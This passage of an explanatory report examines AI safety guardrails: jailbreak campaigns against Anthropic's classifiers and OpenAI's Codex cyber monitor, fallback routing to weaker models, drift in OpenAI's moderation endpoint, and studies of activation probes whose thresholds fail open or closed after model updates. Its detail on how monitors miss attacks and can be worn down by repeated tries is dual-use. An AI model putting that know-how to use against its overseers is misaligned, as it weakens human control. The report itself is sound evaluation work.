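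The two guardrails also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think this makes little difference, because the earlier work found that the classifiers mattered most to the system's robustness. They may be right, but a test with the guardrail on and off would measure how much the model itself contributes.

The final design is a two-stage check like the one Anthropic uses for cybersecurity. In the second stage, a probe and a separate classifier judge suspicious exchanges together. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. In shadow mode on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests.

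By these figures, a switch from the 2025 classifiers to the 2026 ones, or back, would change the outcome of fewer than 5 in every 1,000 ordinary requests. Nearly all users would notice no difference, even if the change mattered a great deal to the few trying to get help with a weapon.

### What OpenAI measured with its monitor on

The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex has detailed results for the cybersecurity monitor, but OpenAI doesn't report what happens to the same attacks with the monitor off. On a deliberately hard test set, the monitor flagged 77.8% of the harmful or high-risk prompts and 88.8% of the harmful or high-risk answers. Only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were harmful or high-risk, an even lower share than for prompts.

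Multiplying these recall figures by the model's refusal rate would give a misleading estimate of how much gets through, because the test items aren't a random sample of what the model answers. OpenAI built part of the test set from jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed.

The attacks on the monitor don't isolate its contribution either. In one campaign, people looking for universal jailbreaks made 21 submissions, 6 of which worked on all six test prompts. OpenAI had chosen the prompts because a version of GPT-5.3-Codex with neither safety training nor blocking would answer them harmfully. That baseline removes both layers at once, so it can't separate the monitor's effect from that of the model's safety training.

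The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, came closer to being able to compare a model with and without its guardrails. OpenAI gave it early access to GPT-5.3-Codex and to a model with the monitor switched on and blocking, but reports a jailbreak result only for the guarded model. After about ten hours of work, the institute had a jailbreak that succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden prompts, given up to 200 tries at each. If every try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.75%. The monitor and the model together would then stop more than 99 in 100 attempts, but someone allowed 200 tries at each prompt would still succeed on most of them.

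To stop people from making repeated attempts, OpenAI uses the monitor's flags to track risk by account, and can restrict or ban an account that collects too many. A test that scores one prompt at a time doesn't measure this protection. A deployer who replaced such a monitor with an equally accurate classifier could still lose protection if the new classifier didn't send its flags to the system that bans accounts.

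Tests with safeguards off show what a model could do if someone misused it. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, it counts refusals as successes to avoid underestimating the model. Measuring what a guardrail adds also requires running the same tasks with the guardrail on.

### When a flag changes which model answers

Some guardrails use a fallback, sending flagged requests to a different model instead of refusing them. The two figures from the on/off test then no longer capture the result. A harmless request flagged by mistake still gets an answer, but the answer may be worse, and a count of refusals misses this. For a harmful request, the benefit depends on how much less the other model can or will do. The tester needs to know how many requests went to the other model and how its answers compare with the original model's.

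OpenAI used a fallback in Codex from the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. The system card published that day mentions routing some high-risk traffic to a less capable model. According to OpenAI's undated help page *Cyber Safety*, that model was GPT-5.2.

It is unclear how much less capable the fallback model, GPT-5.2-thinking, was than GPT-5.3-Codex. On the eleven simulated network attacks for which OpenAI gives results for both models, GPT-5.3-Codex completed ten and GPT-5.2-thinking seven. But in tests by Irregular, an outside security lab, GPT-5.2-thinking scored higher on simulated network attacks (100% against 86%) and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (80% against 72%), and the two tied on evading detection. Irregular ran the models in different software, which may explain some of the gap. If the fallback model is nearly as good at the dangerous task, sending a request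 to it achieves little unless it refuses more often.

Users' more immediate complaint was that they couldn't tell which model they were using. When OpenAI wrote its help page, only the latest alpha (early test) version of the Codex command-line tool showed a notice when a request was rerouted. OpenAI promised notices in its other Codex products within days, but until then the evidence of rerouting was in the request logs.

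*GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a question on the forum Hacker News, came from a user who noticed on 12 February that Codex had become slower and felt different since the morning. The user checked the log for a completed response, which listed the model as `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, another user complained of "false triggers" and reposted what appears to be OpenAI's plan to add notices everywhere.

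The guardrail stayed in place and OpenAI had disclosed the routing in its system card, so this wasn't a silent swap in the sense used here. But people who had chosen one model were getting another, and many had no on-screen notice.

OpenAI expected the checks to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no figure. At first, many of the checks applied to whole accounts, and OpenAI said it planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases. An account-level check could cut one developer off from the chosen model for all their work while barely changing the average across all users. Developers could regain access by verifying their identity through the Trusted Access programme for security work.

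### The wrongful flags of February 2026

A software bug seems to have made things worse. In a Hacker News discussion that usefulposter started in February, a commenter wrote that a bug at OpenAI had caused some users to be flagged for cyber abuse by mistake, and that OpenAI appeared to have fixed it. The OpenAI passage the commenter quoted doesn't mention a bug. OpenAI's help page acknowledges that legitimate work may occasionally trigger a flag, but it gives no dates for a fault, number of affected accounts or description of a repair. The bug is plausible, but its scale and the date of the fix are not established.

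Fixing a bug wouldn't have ended the false positives. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a blog post from the end of April, links to four user reports, one from February and three from April. One person was reorganising the interface of their own program, another was working on an entry for a machine-learning competition, and a third was modifying a video-downloading tool. An OpenAI collaborator thanked one of these users and said the report would help tune the classifier. These reports show that mistakes continued, but not how often.

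By then Codex had notices in its command-line tool and its app, according to the same post. The post quotes a banner that warned of multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk and of slower responses, but the quoted words don't mention a different model. OpenAI has since retired both models from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers, according to the title of a later thread on its developer forum.

### What Claude's users see

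Anthropic's current fallback is more visible and more complicated. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, describes four kinds of flag, and where a request goes depends on both the flag and the model:

| Reason for the flag | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 may answer | Opus 4.8 may answer |
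| Risky biology | No fallback | Opus 5 answers |
| Developing frontier language models | No fallback | Opus 5 answers |
| Extracting the model's hidden reasoning | Blocked | Blocked |

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results, connected services and Claude's memory of earlier conversations. A user who asks for a summary of a security report could therefore get a weaker model because of what somebody else wrote in the report. An on/off test that uses only typed prompts would miss such cases.

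When the switch happens, the product shows the user a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Switching back may not last, because the text that caused the flag is still in the conversation and can cause another flag. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and they decide what to do.

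This gives users far more information when they need it than Codex did in its first weeks. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because the details about Claude come from Anthropic's own description, while the account of Codex includes complaints from users. Anthropic doesn't publish a false-positive rate on the page either, but its billing rules suggest that the rate is higher for cybersecurity than for some other categories. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any answer appears, but only in the three categories where it says its false-positive rates are lowest, and cybersecurity isn't one of them.

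Both companies have a different arrangement for developers who use the models through an API. OpenAI describes no fallback for the cyber models in its API, where suspicious traffic can lead to an error with the code `cyber_policy` or a temporary loss of access. Anthropic leaves fallback off in its API until the developer sets it up. A blocked request there returns the usual success code, 200, with a stop reason, so a program that checks only the success code could treat the response as a finished answer.

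## How a guardrail service changes while the product's code stays the same

When the support chatbot sends Ana's message to a moderation API, the request contains the text and usually the name of a moderation model. The provider's server matches that name to a version each time a request arrives. The deployer's code can therefore stay the same for years while the classifier behind the name changes. This can happen in four ways.

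The first involves an alias. The provider trains a new version, gives it its own number or date, and points the alias to it. The new version scores every request after that. Its answers have the same format as before, so nothing in the deployer's code breaks.

A default works similarly for requests that name no model. The server fills in a name, which the provider can change. A client library could instead fill in the name before sending the request, and then the default might change when the deployer updates the library.

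When a provider retires a version, it sets a shutdown date, after which requests for that version fail. The deployer has to change the name in one line of code, but the rules around that line, such as thresholds and instructions for human reviewers, may stay the same.

The provider can change what the guardrail flags by adding a category, redefining the boundary between two categories, or changing the score at which the service marks a category as violated.

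| Route | Who acts | What the deployer sees | Does a fixed snapshot prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | The provider | Different scores in the same format | Yes, until the provider retires the snapshot |
| Default | The provider, or a deployer who updates a library | Different scores, with no model name in the request to explain them | Yes, because the request then names a version |
| Retirement | The provider sets the date and the deployer edits the code | A notice, then errors | No, because providers retire snapshots too |
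| Categories or policy text | The provider | New fields, more or fewer flags, or only an edited web page | Partly. It fixes the classifier but not the provider's rules |

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a good case to study because it has been through all four since its launch in 2022.

### When "stable" moved too

OpenAI offered two aliases for its early moderation models, `text-moderation-latest` and `text-moderation-stable`. In the forum thread *Moderation Model Changed*, a developer quoted a notice from OpenAI that `text-moderation-latest` would get a new model the next day, 25 August. OpenAI suggested that anyone who preferred a static version switch to `text-moderation-stable`. The year was probably 2023, since the alias doesn't seem to have moved again after January 2024.

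That January, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) announced a new version, `text-moderation-007`, and reported that OpenAI had already pointed both aliases, including "stable", to it. A developer who had followed the advice in August now had a new classifier anyway. By contrast, the same post gave users of the `gpt-3.5-turbo` chat alias two weeks' notice before their model changed. OpenAI had promised advance notice before updating "stable", and may have sent it by email.

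OpenAI published the version and the date, so this wasn't a silent update by Abraham and Bucknall's standard. But the announcement was one short paragraph near the end of a post mostly about other products, and a deployer could easily have missed it. Only requests that named a numbered version would be unaffected the next time OpenAI repointed either alias.

### A default that stayed behind

The developer who quoted the August notice asked what would happen to their calls, which had never named a model. Another user replied that the calls should be fine but suggested checking for false positives. Neither could tell from the request which model handled it.

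The same uncertainty caused the opposite problem after September 2024. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced `omni-moderation-latest`, a model based on GPT-4o that can also check images. It did 42% better than its predecessor in an internal test covering 40 languages. OpenAI gave the model a new name and left the old aliases unchanged, so existing products kept their old classifier unless their developers changed the code.

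Developers who relied on the default could reasonably have believed that they had the new model. In a reply to the announcement on OpenAI's developer forum, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, one developer points out that the API reference listed the new model as the default. When that developer tested a call that named no model, the scores were quite different from the new model's and matched those from `text-moderation-stable`.

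Another developer posted a similar test in *Choose the latest Moderation model*, using the question "Which artist could help with a murder?" When the call didn't specify a model, the response listed `text-moderation-007`, which gave the question a violence score of 0.07 and didn't flag it. The new model scored it 0.40 and flagged it. Two products that both "used OpenAI's moderation" could therefore have treated the same message differently because of one optional line of code, though it's debatable whether such an odd question deserves a flag.

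Neither test shows which alias the default followed. According to OpenAI's *text-moderation*, a documentation page for the old models, both aliases pointed to `text-moderation-007`, so specifying either alias, or no model, would have produced the same scores.

The response doesn't always identify the model version either. When the second developer requested `omni-moderation-latest`, the response repeated the alias instead of giving a version. A deployer who logged only that name would see no difference after the alias moved to a new version.

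OpenAI shut down the old models at the end of October 2025, so either the default had changed by then or calls that named no model began to fail. OpenAI's *Changelog*, a public list of updates to its API, has no entry for either event, though OpenAI does record some changes of default there. In May 2026, for example, it listed a longer default period for keeping customers' prompts in its cache.

### New categories, and a new meaning for a flag

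The 2024 model also added two categories to the endpoint. `illicit` covers advice on wrongdoing such as shoplifting, and `illicit/violent` covers advice on wrongdoing that involves violence. A program that checked a fixed list of categories would ignore the new ones, but one that acted on the overall flag could start blocking messages that it used to allow. In the murder example, two of the three categories that the new model marked as violated were new.

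The new categories are also among those the model classifies less accurately. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives each category's AUPRC, which measures how well the model's scores separate harmful from harmless items (1 is perfect). It is 0.75 for `illicit` and 0.73 for `illicit/violent`, compared with 0.95 for sexual content and 0.88 for violence. Threatening harassment, an older category, scores lower than all of these, at 0.64. These comparisons are rough, because AUPRC also depends on how common harmful items are in each category's test data.

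Image support could bring a change of this kind in future. In 2024 OpenAI supported images in six categories and said it was working on more, but its moderation guide still lists the same six. For the other seven, including hate, an image sent without text always gets a score of 0. If OpenAI added image support for hate, a deployer who used the alias might start to see real scores for these images. Products that had treated 0 as "checked and harmless" would have been misreading the earlier scores, since those images were never checked for hate.

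OpenAI has also changed its definition of a flag. *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, a learner's post on the DeepLearning.AI forum, quotes older documentation in which a flag meant that the content violated OpenAI's usage policies. The current guide describes flagged content only as potentially harmful. A deployer who tells users that flagged messages break OpenAI's rules may therefore be giving them an outdated explanation, even if the classifier hasn't changed. Pinning a model snapshot doesn't prevent this, because the wording is on OpenAI's website and in the deployer's own notices.

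### The retirement, and one report of a thousand flags

On 28 April 2025 OpenAI notified developers that it would remove the old moderation models in six months. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its record of retired models, lists 27 October 2025 as the shutdown date for `text-moderation-007` and both aliases, and `omni-moderation` as the recommended replacement. A deployer who had fixed the version at 007 also had to switch models.

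OpenAI usually gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, and it emails customers who are still using it. It reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. That exception could matter more for a guardrail than for most software, because a serious weakness in a classifier might well count as a safety reason.

Changing the model's name in the code takes a minute, but finding new thresholds can take much longer. The developer adharbertwork described this problem before the deadline in *Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive*. The developer was checking a few thousand items a day with custom thresholds, and the old model flagged around 10 of them. In a test, the new model flagged about 1,000, almost half the items. Raising the thresholds still left a lot of flags.

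This is one unverified report. The developer posted no examples, so it is impossible to tell how many of the extra flags were mistakes and how many caught harmful items that the old model had missed. It is also strange that raising the thresholds didn't work. The program may have been reading OpenAI's own true-or-false values, which a deployer's thresholds don't affect.

Another user explained that the new model's scores were on a different scale, so old thresholds no longer applied. As a stopgap, this user suggested flagging an item only when OpenAI flagged it and its score also passed the developer's own threshold, but admitted that some harmful items might get through. The user thought the new model was supposed to flag items at about 0.5, but that can't be right for every category, because the model marked the murder question as violent at 0.40.

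OpenAI gave developers plenty of notice of this change, but the users whose messages the product checked probably got none. If adharbertwork had deployed the new model without further adjustment, those users would have seen about a hundred times as many flags.

### Should old thresholds still work?

OpenAI hasn't withdrawn its warning that policies built on its moderation scores may need recalibration, although in its launch posts it seems to promise that this shouldn't happen again. In older documentation, it had told developers not to read the scores as probabilities. It designed the new model's scores to be calibrated, so about 80% of items scored around 0.8 should violate the policy. It expected thresholds to work "very similarly" when it launched later models.

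adharbertwork's experience doesn't disprove OpenAI's promise, which covered moving from the calibrated model to its successors, not the move from the old models. Scores shifted in both directions in that move. When the developer who tested the default ran one text through both models, its harassment score rose from 0.46 to 0.89 and its graphic violence score fell from 0.46 to 0.18.

The warning is also older than calibration. OpenAI's documentation had nearly the same sentence at the time of `text-moderation-001`, and it may have been left over from then. A deployer should still follow it, because calibration describes averages over many items, and two well-calibrated models can give the same message quite different scores.

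OpenAI's promise has probably never had a real test, because `omni-moderation-latest` doesn't appear to have moved:

- In May 2026, OpenAI's *omni-moderation*, the model's documentation page, listed one dated snapshot, `omni-moderation-2024-09-26`, and showed the alias leading to it.
- OpenAI's information sheet of 2 June 2026 describes the same snapshot, with test results from its release.
- The *Changelog* lists no move of the alias up to August 2026. This is weak evidence, since it doesn't list the move of January 2024 either.
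- In November 2026, OpenAI had no moderation model on its list of upcoming retirements, so the 2024 snapshot was not about to disappear.

Together, these documents make it likely that the alias pointed to the same version for its first 20 months, although OpenAI had said it planned to upgrade the model continuously. But the documents all come from OpenAI, and none reports repeated measurements of the scores. The current moderation guide doesn't specify which snapshot the alias points to.

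If the alias still points to the 2024 snapshot, developers can put the dated name in their code now. This shouldn't change any scores, and the next move of the alias won't affect them. The examples in OpenAI's guide use the alias, so developers who copy them will get the next version whenever OpenAI releases it.

### What other version controls offer

Google Cloud gives deployers a more explicit choice in Model Armor, its service for screening prompts and answers. According to Google Cloud's *Set the filter version*, a deployer can tie a template of filter settings to a specific filter version or to an alias called Stable or Latest. Google suggests a specific version for critical systems whose detection logic mustn't change, and Latest for testing new filters before they reach users.

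Stable moves to new detection models automatically once they pass Google's validation, which may not include anything like the deployer's own traffic. The name means that Google considers the version ready for use, not that it will stay the same. A fixed version applies to every filter in the template, so a deployer who wants an improvement to one filter has to accept whatever has changed in the others.

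OpenAI's handling of some of its other models is a better example than its handling of its moderation endpoint. On 13 January 2026 it moved several aliases for speech, audio and video models, listed each move in the *Changelog*, and named the previous snapshots for anyone who wanted to keep them. A deployer who noticed a problem could return to the previous snapshot the same day. OpenAI's `chat-latest` alias is much less predictable, since it follows the model in ChatGPT and changes regularly. OpenAI lists those changes too, but recommends a different model for production use.

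The surest way to prevent a provider from changing a guardrail is to run a copy of it. OpenAI released two safety models, `gpt-oss-safeguard-120b` and `gpt-oss-safeguard-20b`, through Hugging Face in October 2025. A deployer that downloads one and runs it on its own machines decides when to replace it, and no provider can shut it down or swap it for another model by re-pointing an alias.

Pinning a version, by snapshot or download, gives up fast updates, which are one attraction of a separate service. An alias may deliver a fix for a new jailbreak overnight, and Google offers Stable for this reason. A sensible deployer might pin a version and check for new ones every month, but that takes staff. A small company may be safer with an alias that someone else maintains than with a snapshot it forgets to update.

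### What tests over time can and can't separate

Release notes only cover changes that a provider announces, so somebody has to send the same prompts repeatedly and compare the results to find unannounced ones. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) tried this on a small scale with seven Claude models in *Test Before You Deploy*. They wrote 25 programming prompts, ran each three to five times by hand on Anthropic's website, and checked whether the answers worked and followed instructions.

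A database function generated by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, while Sonnet 4.5 gave stable results on both days. The researchers took this as a sign of unannounced changes to Anthropic's infrastructure. But they also found that the same prompt sometimes produced code that passed in one run and failed in another, so a single failure could easily be chance.

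The result closest to moderation came from a prompt with missing data. Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned an empty result because of security concerns, while the older Haiku 3.5 produced the requested output. This is a difference between models rather than a change in one model over time, and it does not show whether the caution came from the models' training or from a separate check.

Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that when a hosted model starts to behave differently, a deployer usually can't tell whether the cause is new weights, a revised safety policy, a change in the software that serves the model, or ordinary randomness. They cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. They also cite Anthropic's account of three bugs in August 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of Sonnet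 4 requests. Users affected by that bug might well have wrongly blamed a new model or a stricter filter.

This evidence supports the claim that hosted AI services can change noticeably while keeping the same name, but it doesn't show how often guardrails do. A provider could often say in one sentence whether the model has changed, as OpenAI did in February 2026 when it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster and said that the model and its weights were unchanged. A separate moderation endpoint is easier to study than a chatbot because no other model sits behind it. If the same text gets clearly different scores on two dates, the moderation service must have changed, although the change could be in its classifier or in the software around it.

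Chishti and colleagues propose that deployers write down the behaviour they require, test for it, and reject any update that fails the tests. This works well when the provider offers dated snapshots or gives notice of a retirement, because the deployer can test the new version before switching. With an alias, the new version is already handling users' messages by the time the deployer can test it.

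## Why a fixed threshold can block more or less after an update

An update can change how much a guardrail blocks when the deployer keeps the same threshold. The jump from 10 flags to 1,000 in one developer's test of OpenAI's new moderation model was an extreme case. Smaller shifts in the scores can also have this effect, even if the guardrail still tells harmful prompts from harmless ones as well as it did before. Someone who tests only that ability will miss the change.

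### The arithmetic of shifted scores

Suppose a guardrail's scores for harmless prompts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s. The false-positive rate at threshold T is the part of the curve at or above T:

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ((T − m)/s)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With m = 0, s = 1 and T = 2.326, the guardrail flags 1% of harmless prompts. Suppose harmful prompts score 3 points higher on average, with the same spread. The table shows what happens if an update moves every score but the threshold stays the same.

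| What the update does to every score | Harmless prompts flagged | Flags per million harmless requests | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 10,000 | 75% |
| Adds 1 | 9.2% | 92,000 | 95% |
| Subtracts 0.5 | 0.24% | 2,400 | 57% |
| Multiplies by 1.5 | 6.0% | 60,000 | 93% |

Adding 1 produces about 82,000 extra wrong flags per million harmless requests, and users would probably complain. Subtracting 0.5 is harder to notice because complaints would fall, and users are unlikely to report that a guardrail failed to block them.

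The lower the target false-positive rate, the larger the relative increase. If the deployer had aimed for a rate of 5%, adding 1 to the scores would raise it about fivefold, to 26%. With a target of 0.1%, the rate would rise about eighteenfold, to 1.8%.

### Why the usual measure of ranking misses this

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of how well a classifier ranks items. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

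The ten prompts from the earlier example form 16 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. The harmful prompt scores higher in 15 of them, so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94. An update can leave the AUROC unchanged and still change which prompts the threshold of 0.50 flags. If the update adds 0.05 to every score, the threshold flags two harmless prompts instead of one. If it halves every score, the threshold flags nothing.

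That is because adding the same amount to two numbers can't change which is larger. The same goes for any other change that keeps the scores in order, so all four rows of the table have an AUROC of about 0.983. A provider could truthfully report that its classifier ranks prompts as well as before while its customers see nine times as many wrong refusals.

### Classifiers that read the model's activations

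Model updates can cause this problem directly when the guardrail reads the model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes a prompt. Such a guardrail is usually a linear probe, which multiplies each number from one layer by a weight learned from labelled examples, then adds up the results and a constant. If the total reaches the threshold T, the guardrail flags the prompt.

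Probes need little computation because they reuse numbers the model has already computed. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model, while adding almost no computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a probe pass only its uncertain cases to a language model. This combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone and used the language model less than 10% of the time. Their findings informed probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

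A probe's weights are fitted to one model's internal activations. After that model is updated, the same prompt can produce different activations, and the probe cannot adjust for the change.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured the effect on ranking in two open-weight models. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests. Fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) did so in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method. Probes for private information deteriorated most. Duan also recorded how many harmful prompts the probes could catch at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%, but not how the false-positive rate changed if the threshold stayed the same.

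### What Shire and Kim measured

In the preprint *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes on harmful and harmless prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the underlying model with an updated version and left the probe and threshold unchanged. They tested 16 public updates, two of them on a second dataset as well, for a total of 18 cases.

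Eight of the nine cases in Phase 1 involved turning a base model, which only continues text, into an instruct model, which follows instructions. The ninth was a new version of a base model. Phase 2 had nine more cases, mostly new versions of instruct models and later steps in their training.

Shire and Kim counted a guardrail as "failing closed" if its false-positive rate at least doubled, and as "failing open" if that rate fell by half or more. These terms usually describe what happens when a check returns an error, but here the check kept working and became stricter or looser.

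In Phase 1, the guardrail became stricter in 8 of 9 cases. In Phase 2, it became stricter in 2 of 9 and looser in 1. The other seven cases across both phases stayed between half and double the original rate. These are some of the results, with the false-positive rate after the update as a multiple of the rate before:

| Update | Change in false-positive rate | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
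| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 times | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 times | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.3 times | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B, last training step | 0.9 times | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 times | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

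The first row shows the largest rise, with the false-positive rate going from 1.01% to 15.12%, or from about 10,000 to 151,000 flags per million harmless requests. The multiple is 17.4 rather than 15 because it is the average of the ratios from many random splits of the data. The guardrail became looser only in the last row, where it lost half its detections.

AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in each of the 18 cases. Every probe would have counted as healthy under Duan's criteria, which flag a fall of 0.05 or a value below 0.70.

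People with questions like Ana's would have been among the worst affected. Shire and Kim also tried 250 harmless XSTest prompts written to sound dangerous. With a probe halfway through the layers of the Mistral base model, the update raised the share of these prompts that was flagged from 5.3% to 48.0%.

Shire and Kim warn against concluding that turning a base model into an instruct model disrupts a probe more than later updates do, because the prompt format also differed between phases. In Phase 1 every model got the bare prompt, while in Phase 2 the instruct models got it in their usual chat format. The probe's design matters as well. When they had the Phase 2 probes read only the last position of the formatted prompt, instead of averaging over the user's words, no case became stricter and three became looser. They also chose the layer afresh for that test, so it doesn't isolate the cause,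 but it suggests that the direction of the change is hard to predict.

The basic finding has some support from an anonymous submission that Shire and Kim cite, which was made public in October 2026. It reports that probes kept their rankings across training stages while a threshold set for 5% drifted. Different hardware is an unlikely explanation. When Shire and Kim ran identical weights on two types of graphics processor, the false-positive rate changed by less than 1%, though they tried this with only one model.

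All the models were open-weight and had at most 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Shire and Kim make no claim about deployed systems, and they assume rather than show that someone would update a model and keep the old threshold.

### Two moments, and which results were registered

Shire and Kim explain the changes with what they call a two-moment model. The two moments are the mean and the standard deviation of the harmless scores. The model takes each harmless prompt's old score and adjusts it:

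f̃(x) = μ₁ + (f_pre(x) − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

Here f_pre(x) is the score of prompt x before the update, μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it. They divide the false-positive rate of the adjusted scores at the old threshold by the rate before the update, average this ratio over five probes, and compare it with the observed ratio. The model keeps the actual shape of the old score distribution rather than assuming a bell curve.

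The model explains the change but does not predict it, because μ₁ and σ₁ are calculated from the post-update scores of the same prompts whose false-positive rate it reproduces.

This is the best-supported part of the study, because Shire and Kim registered its predictions before any Phase 2 evaluation scores existed. The two-moment model, which allows both the mean and the spread to move, predicted the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 measurements (nine updates at seven layers each), against a registered target of 80%. A simpler model that allowed only the mean to move did so in 73.0%. However, most of the 63 had barely moved, which makes them easy to predict. Among the 22 that did move, the two-moment model was within the same factor in 77.3%. Shire and Kim selected those 22 after seeing the scores and label that result descriptive.

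The counts by phase, the rise to 15.12% and the AUROC comparison are also descriptive. The researchers wrote the classification of cases as stricter or looser after they had all the scores. They registered their predictions as dated entries in their own repository, not in a public registry. Of the 107 registered predictions, 69 held, 24 failed, 8 were refuted or unsupported, and 6 had no clear outcome. Reporting that many failures is a point in the study's favour.

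### A check that needs no new labels

A deployer can also use the formula for the false-positive rate to check for a change after an update. Shire and Kim keep the harmless prompts originally used to set the threshold, score them with the updated model, and compare 1 − Φ((T − m)/s) before and after. They raise an alarm if the estimated rate has at least doubled or at least halved. The check requires no new labels, because the deployer already knows that the stored prompts are harmless.

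The alarm was tested on 156 measurements from many layers of the Phase 1 models, not only the 18 main cases. It flagged 91.8% of the measurements in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and cleared 89.8% of the rest. A rule based on AUROC flagged only 1.9% of the measurements with such a change. A standard statistical test for any change in the scores flagged 96.6% of them but cleared only 54.3% of the rest, so it would have caused a lot of needless work.

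These results are descriptive and have no error bars. Counting how many stored prompts reached the threshold did about as well as the formula, flagging 0.936 and clearing 0.886, so a deployer could use the count instead.

### Resetting the threshold

If the rate has moved, the deployer can recalibrate by choosing a new threshold from the stored prompts' new scores. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the new threshold goes near the tenth-highest score. In the nine Phase 1 cases, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target without changing the probe.

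Recalibration restores the false-positive rate but not necessarily the old level of detection. For the Mistral base model, the probe flagged 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after recalibration. It reached the 79.1% in the table only while also flagging 15% of harmless prompts. A deployer therefore also needs some labelled harmful prompts to find out what the guardrail still catches.

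The averages also don't show how uncertain a single reset is. According to *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026), a deployer needs about 4/(r²p) harmless prompts, where p is the target rate and r is the acceptable relative error. Keeping a 1% rate within a quarter of its value takes 6,400 prompts, and a 0.1% rate takes 64,000. By this formula, a deployer who aims for 1% with only 1,000 prompts could easily end up anywhere between 0.4% and 1.6%.

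The stored prompts also have to resemble what users send. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a guardrail that compares texts. During calibration, its threshold flagged none of the 192 harmless replies from each of two models. When the researchers changed the request templates and source formats, the same threshold flagged 7.81% of one model's harmless replies and 35.94% of the other's. A shop that calibrates on last year's English-language messages could similarly flag more harmless messages after it opens in Brazil and customers write in Portuguese.

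Finally, the deployer has to protect the store. The threshold depends on the few highest scores, so a few prompts that don't belong in the store can raise it. Shire and Kim found that if the wrong entries made up 1% of a store of 1,000, the recalibrated guardrail flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. It would still run and would rarely flag a harmless user's prompts. It makes sense to limit who can write to the store, log every change, and compare the store with a protected copy before each use. Refilling it automatically from live traffic would be risky because the wrong prompts could get in.

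Duan proposes a different repair, which translates the new model's activations back into the old model's terms. It restored the ranking in all 111 cases that needed it. Shire and Kim tried two versions of this repair, and neither reliably returned the false-positive rate to its target, so a deployer who uses it would still have to check the threshold.

### What carries over to separate text classifiers

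A classifier that reads only text doesn't use the model's activations, so Ana's message gets the same score if the deployer replaces the model. Duan notes that this makes text guardrails easier to reuse across models. Replacing the model can still change how much an output check blocks, even with the same classifier, because the new model writes different answers and more or fewer of them may reach the threshold.

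Shire and Kim's numbers therefore don't imply that 8 in 9 updates to a moderation API will make it stricter. But the same arithmetic applies, because a text classifier's scores can also change when its provider retrains it. Berlin, who works on AI security products at Cisco, treats this as routine because new attacks force frequent retraining, which tends to change the scores each time.

He proposes converting each release's raw scores to a fixed scale on which 0.3 always means a 1% false-positive rate and 0.5 always means 0.1%. Customers could then keep their thresholds through every update. The idea is sensible, but his published test used only one fraud detector on credit-card transactions, and it involved no retraining or text. The method also calibrates the false-positive rates on the provider's harmless samples, which may be very different from the deployer's.

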